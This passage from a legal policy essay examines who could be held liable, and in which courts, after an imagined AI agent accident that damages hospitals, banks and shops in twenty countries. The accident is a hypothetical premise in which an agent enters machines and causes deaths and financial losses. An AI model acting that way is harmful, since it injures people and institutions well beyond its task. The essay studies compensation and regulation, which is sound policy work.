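Lawyers still disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Governments have accepted it as a voluntary norm, but only some consider it law, according to UNIDIR. The norm concerns the use of a state's territory for internationally wrongful acts, which fits a deliberate attack better than an accident. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention do cover accidents, but only when the harm comes through an activity's "physical consequences". Deaths in hospitals might qualify, but frozen payments probably would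 not.

The Commission could eventually clear some of this up. In 2025 it took up due diligence as a general topic, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered a first report in the spring of 2026. *Statement on the First Report on Compensation* (Oyarzábal, 2026) discusses a second new project, on compensation for wrongful acts. Neither project is likely to produce an answer soon. The Commission's earlier work on liability took almost three decades, and Oyarzábal recalled that the International Law Association had abandoned its study of due diligence because it could not find a method that worked across different fields.

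In the meantime, claimants would benefit from a recognised list of what a careful host country does. Luo (2026) proposes building one around cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, preserve records and restrict access. Governments would meet their duty under international law by regulating these companies, which would owe no general duty under that law themselves. Regulation would be stricter where the potential harm or the provider's control is greater. A rule that data centres must act on an official shutdown order within hours would fit this approach, but it would not have helped in the imaginary accident because the authorities did not give the order until the third day.

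#### How much of the loss could a state owe?

A claimant would also have to show that the breach caused the damage. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (internationallaw.blog, 2026) lists a direct link and foreseeability as parts of the legal test.

The country with the data centre could not have prevented the damage that the agent did before the warning. Excluding that damage would halve the claim from $40 billion to $20 billion. A tribunal might then reject another $12 billion in lost trade as too remote, as the Trail tribunal did with local businesses' losses. That would leave at most $8 billion, a fifth of the total loss, for twenty governments to share.

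A claim against the developer's country could in principle cover the whole accident, but causation would be harder to prove. The claimant would have to show that a reasonable regulator would have required a particular test, that the agent would have failed it, and that the company would then have fixed or withdrawn the agent. If the agent would have passed every test regulators could reasonably have demanded in advance, the failure to test it did not cause the accident.

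The ICJ's climate opinion confirmed that a claim does not fail merely because the harm came from several states. But the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule that an absent state had broken the law. A claim about the slow response to the warning would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether the developer's country regulated the company properly.

#### Could a court hear the claim?

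The United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development, do not accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* records that the United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its acceptance. The People's Republic of China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise an earlier Chinese government's 1946 declaration. France, home of the AI company Mistral, does not accept compulsory jurisdiction either. ASIL's *International Law in Brief* counts 75 states that accept it, including Iceland, which joined in February 2026.

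A treaty clause could still give the Court jurisdiction, as aviation treaties might have done for Iran, but no similar treaty obviously covers hospital computers. If the developer were American or Chinese, an affected state would therefore be in much the same position as West Germany in 1986, and the developer's country could also veto action in the Security Council. Under the decision rule in the previous section, even a $40 billion loss is hardly worth claiming for when the state has almost no chance of finding a forum to hear the claim.

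The prospects would be better if the data centre were in Canada, which accepts the Court's jurisdiction. But Canada's declaration of August 2023 excludes disputes with other Commonwealth countries and requires six months' notice of a claim. A state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction only after the accident would have to wait a year before suing. Canada could also argue, with some justification, that an American company had built the agent and earned the profits. Affected governments might then prefer to pursue the company, much as the Rhine states left Sandoz to deal with the claims.

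### A suit against the developer

Hospitals, banks, shops and the families of people who died could sue the developer under national law, and their governments could also sue over losses at public hospitals. They would have to prove causation, loss and, depending on the country, either negligence or a product defect. Many legal systems do not compensate financial loss without injury or property damage, so most shops would recover little of the $24 billion. The developer's own customers might have a claim under their contracts, but software contracts often cap what the supplier owes.

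The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some of these victims by treating software as a product and making its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so an injured patient could use the directive but the hospital and the bank could not.

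Claimants would probably want to sue in their own country. Large AI developers have offices, customers and often data centres in many countries, so a court in an affected state might find assets to seize, which Austrian courts could not do after Chernobyl. Suing where the developer is based would give claimants access to more of its assets, but that court could refuse to hear foreigners' claims. In May 1986, for example, an American judge ruled that victims of the Bhopal gas leak should sue in India instead.

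The evidence could be better than in any of the river cases. The agent's logs might record every command to the second and the address of each machine it entered, which would avoid disputes like the one over which of several poisons had killed the eels. But the developer would hold the best logs, and routine deletion could destroy them before a court acted. The data centre would probably have separate records, which claimants could compare with the developer's. The logs would also show what the agent did more clearly than why it did it, so proof of negligence might depend on internal test results.

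#### How much money could a developer find?

In the imaginary accident, the developer's insurance and assets cover 21 per cent of the loss. If lost trade is excluded, the loss falls to $16 billion, and they cover about half of it. Both figures assume that the company sells everything it owns and has no other creditors. An AI company's value also depends heavily on its staff and its customers' trust, and both could disappear after such an accident.

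Real AI companies differ greatly in how much they could pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. That year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, could pay for the whole imaginary accident with about five months' profit.

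| Amount | US dollars | Share of the invented $40 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented developer's liability insurance | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Invented developer's insurance and other assets | $8.5 billion | 21% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, 2025 | Up to $0.3 billion | Under 1% |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| Microsoft's net profit, year to June 2025 | About $102 billion | 255% |

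A suit against a company like Microsoft could therefore end in a negotiated settlement that the company survives, as happened after the Sandoz spill. If the developer were smaller, the victims could win and still collect nothing, as Hungary did.

#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and run them. If the contractor had used such a model on a rented server, the developer would have had no logs and no way to switch the agent off. The contractor would be the obvious defendant, but a small firm could not pay for damage in twenty countries.

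It is unclear whether the victims could then sue the company that released the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the law has not settled what the American company owes. The company could argue that it lost control of the model when it published the weights, and that someone else removed the safeguards. A court might reply that the company could have predicted both when it chose to publish.

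Rich companies release some open-weight models, so victims may still have a defendant that can pay. The worst case is a model released by a small group or a bankrupt firm. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

### A payment without admitting liability

The company that developed the AI or the government of its home country could offer an ex gratia payment. Victims would have to prove very little, but they could not compel either to make an offer.

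The most likely payments are to the families of the dead. The higher rate in the Iran Air settlement was $300,000 per death. If the developer's country paid that for each of the 600 deaths, the total would be $180 million, which is less than half of one per cent of the loss and easily affordable for a large economy. Such a payment would also suit a government that wanted to protect its AI industry, because it could express regret without discussing what its regulators should have done.

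A government would find it harder to offer anything for the other losses. The United States could give Japan $2 million in 1955 without expecting many other governments to ask for money. After an AI accident in twenty countries, the other nineteen would expect the same terms as the first to be paid. If the government gave each country $100 million, it would spend $2 billion and still cover only 5 per cent of the damage. It might pay its allies and ignore the rest, a difference in treatment that the Marshall Islanders experienced in the 1950s.

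### Affected states pay their own people

The governments of the affected states would probably provide most of the money, just as West Germany paid its own farmers after Chernobyl. They could set up payment schemes within weeks, without having to prove who was at fault. That speed would matter because hospital patients would need treatment and shops would need cash long before any court had examined the AI system's logs.

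The average affected state in the scenario loses $2 billion. That would be 0.1 per cent of annual output for a country that produces $2 trillion a year, but 10 per cent for one that produces $20 billion, so a poor country could not simply copy the West German scheme. Tran points out that private insurance would not fill this gap either, because many countries have underdeveloped insurance markets. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme paid people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without proof of fault, which is a precedent for helping such victims from a common fund.

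A government could also compensate victims and take over their claims, as insurers do. The developer would then face one state with a $2 billion claim and good lawyers, rather than thousands of shops. But if banks had disconnected healthy systems as a precaution, the developer could blame the banks for the resulting losses, as the Soviet Union blamed other countries' food bans for losses after Chernobyl.

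### Strict liability and shared funds

Tran's paper draws on other dangerous industries for ways to fill these gaps. It considers strict liability and channelled liability, which directs all claims to one company, as the nuclear treaties do. A pooled fund would pay when that company could not.

The nuclear compensation system in much of Western Europe combines these features in layers. Tran lists at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country with the plant and €300 million from the member states together. That makes €1.5 billion, or about 4 per cent of the hypothetical loss, so even an exact copy of this system for AI would leave victims uncompensated for most of the damage.

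It would also be hard to decide which company should pay. A reactor has one operator with a large plant, but Tran notes that an AI system may have passed through several companies, the last of which may be a start-up in a poor country. In the imaginary accident, channelling all claims to the contractor would be disastrous for the victims, while channelling them to the developer would make $8.5 billion available. Nuclear claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI accident may not happen in any one country, so a treaty would have to name a court in some other way.

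Tran's strongest objection to a public guarantee is that taxpayers would cover the losses while AI companies kept the profits, which could encourage recklessness. A government could reduce this problem by charging developers in advance, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called in 2025 for compulsory insurance like that of nuclear operators. Tran also suggests that slow government action might do less harm after an AI accident than in a pandemic or a financial crash, which would weaken the case for public money. This argument is less convincing if the accident affects hospitals.

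Politics may be the biggest obstacle. The United States and China are competing over AI, and Tran expects distrust between them to make any agreement on liability or insurance difficult. Tran therefore compares designs without proposing a particular institution. Governments could consider a liability treaty, a standing compensation fund or a claims commission. But a fund without the two largest AI powers would leave out the companies most likely to cause a very large loss.

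### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

A claim against the developer's country would be easier if international law already required that country to regulate powerful AI systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that it does. The paper relies on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious or irreversible danger does not justify delay, and considers it a general principle of international law. It combines this principle with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. It concludes that states must act against the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how likely it is.

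If a court accepted this, a government that had passed no AI rules would have breached its duty. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed. The ICJ said in its 2010 judgment on the pulp mills in Uruguay that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Most governments also now have some AI rules, and a court could not tell from a general duty to regulate whether those rules were good enough.

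The argument from the right to life is also weaker when the victims live abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal sue more than 30 other countries over climate change, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, though, has taken a broader view of when a state is responsible for cross-border harm. The duty that Druzin and colleagues describe is therefore more useful as a reason for governments to regulate now than as a ready basis for claims by the twenty affected states.

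### What governments would have to agree in advance

Governments are more likely to agree on rules before an accident, when many of them do not know whether they would pay or receive money. In November 2026, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gave several governments and AI companies a chance to agree on some of the steps.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, full text at Government.nl), policymakers recognise the need for legal frameworks to "clarify responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", including damage across borders. This goes further than governments' Call for Control in September, which did not mention compensation. But recognising this need does not commit anyone to a law. The frameworks are also meant both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. These purposes may conflict, since a low cap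 on liability would give companies certainty but leave the people affected with little protection.

| Step to agree in advance | Effect in the imaginary accident | In the Paris Call? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to other countries within hours | Banks and hospitals could disconnect systems before the agent reached them | Support for rapid alerts, without a deadline |
| Preserved evidence | Claimants could use logs before the developer deleted them | No |
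| Proof of insurance | Victims could rely on a known minimum sum | No |
| Consent to a forum | A tribunal could hear claims against all three source states | No |
| Interim payments | Hospitals could replace equipment before anyone settled who was at fault | No |

The signatories' promises on alerts are fairly weak. They commit to sharing information and to early warning, but only to "exploring" whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The Call for Control also asked for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. EU law goes further and requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but that duty does not require them to warn potential victims abroad, such as a hospital in Brazil.

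Many of the most important countries and companies did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counted six signatory countries, while the Dutch government lists nine, including Britain and Japan. Some countries may have signed later, since Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported that the call remained open to others. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak.

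Giving notice of accidents and preserving evidence look like the easiest steps to agree on next. Within months of Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and keeping logs is cheap. Developers could leave sealed copies of an AI agent's logs with a neutral institution, which would open them only after a serious accident, much as Russia and China set aside water samples from the Songhua. Developers would object that the logs contain customers' secrets, so the rules would have to limit who could read them.

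Interim payments might also be possible if they left liability open, as ex gratia payments do. A developer could pay a fixed sum into a fund within, say, 30 days and subtract it from any later judgment. Proof of insurance would be harder to agree on because it would cost companies money every year. Consent to a forum would probably be hardest, given the American and Chinese record with the ICJ.

### Accidents too large to compensate

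None of this would help after the worst outcomes Druzin and colleagues have in mind. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim or pay. A smaller catastrophe could also destroy the courts, banks and insurers that compensation depends on. Critics of liability can reasonably argue that governments should focus on prevention.

Liability also loses its power to deter well before that point. The imaginary developer can lose at most $8.5 billion, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $4 trillion accident than a $40 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the policy limit, and no insurer could cover $4 trillion.

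The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial answer. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for some of that risk while it was still in business and able to pay. But courts would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe. Such estimates would be very uncertain, and relying on one could ruin a company over a disaster that never happened.
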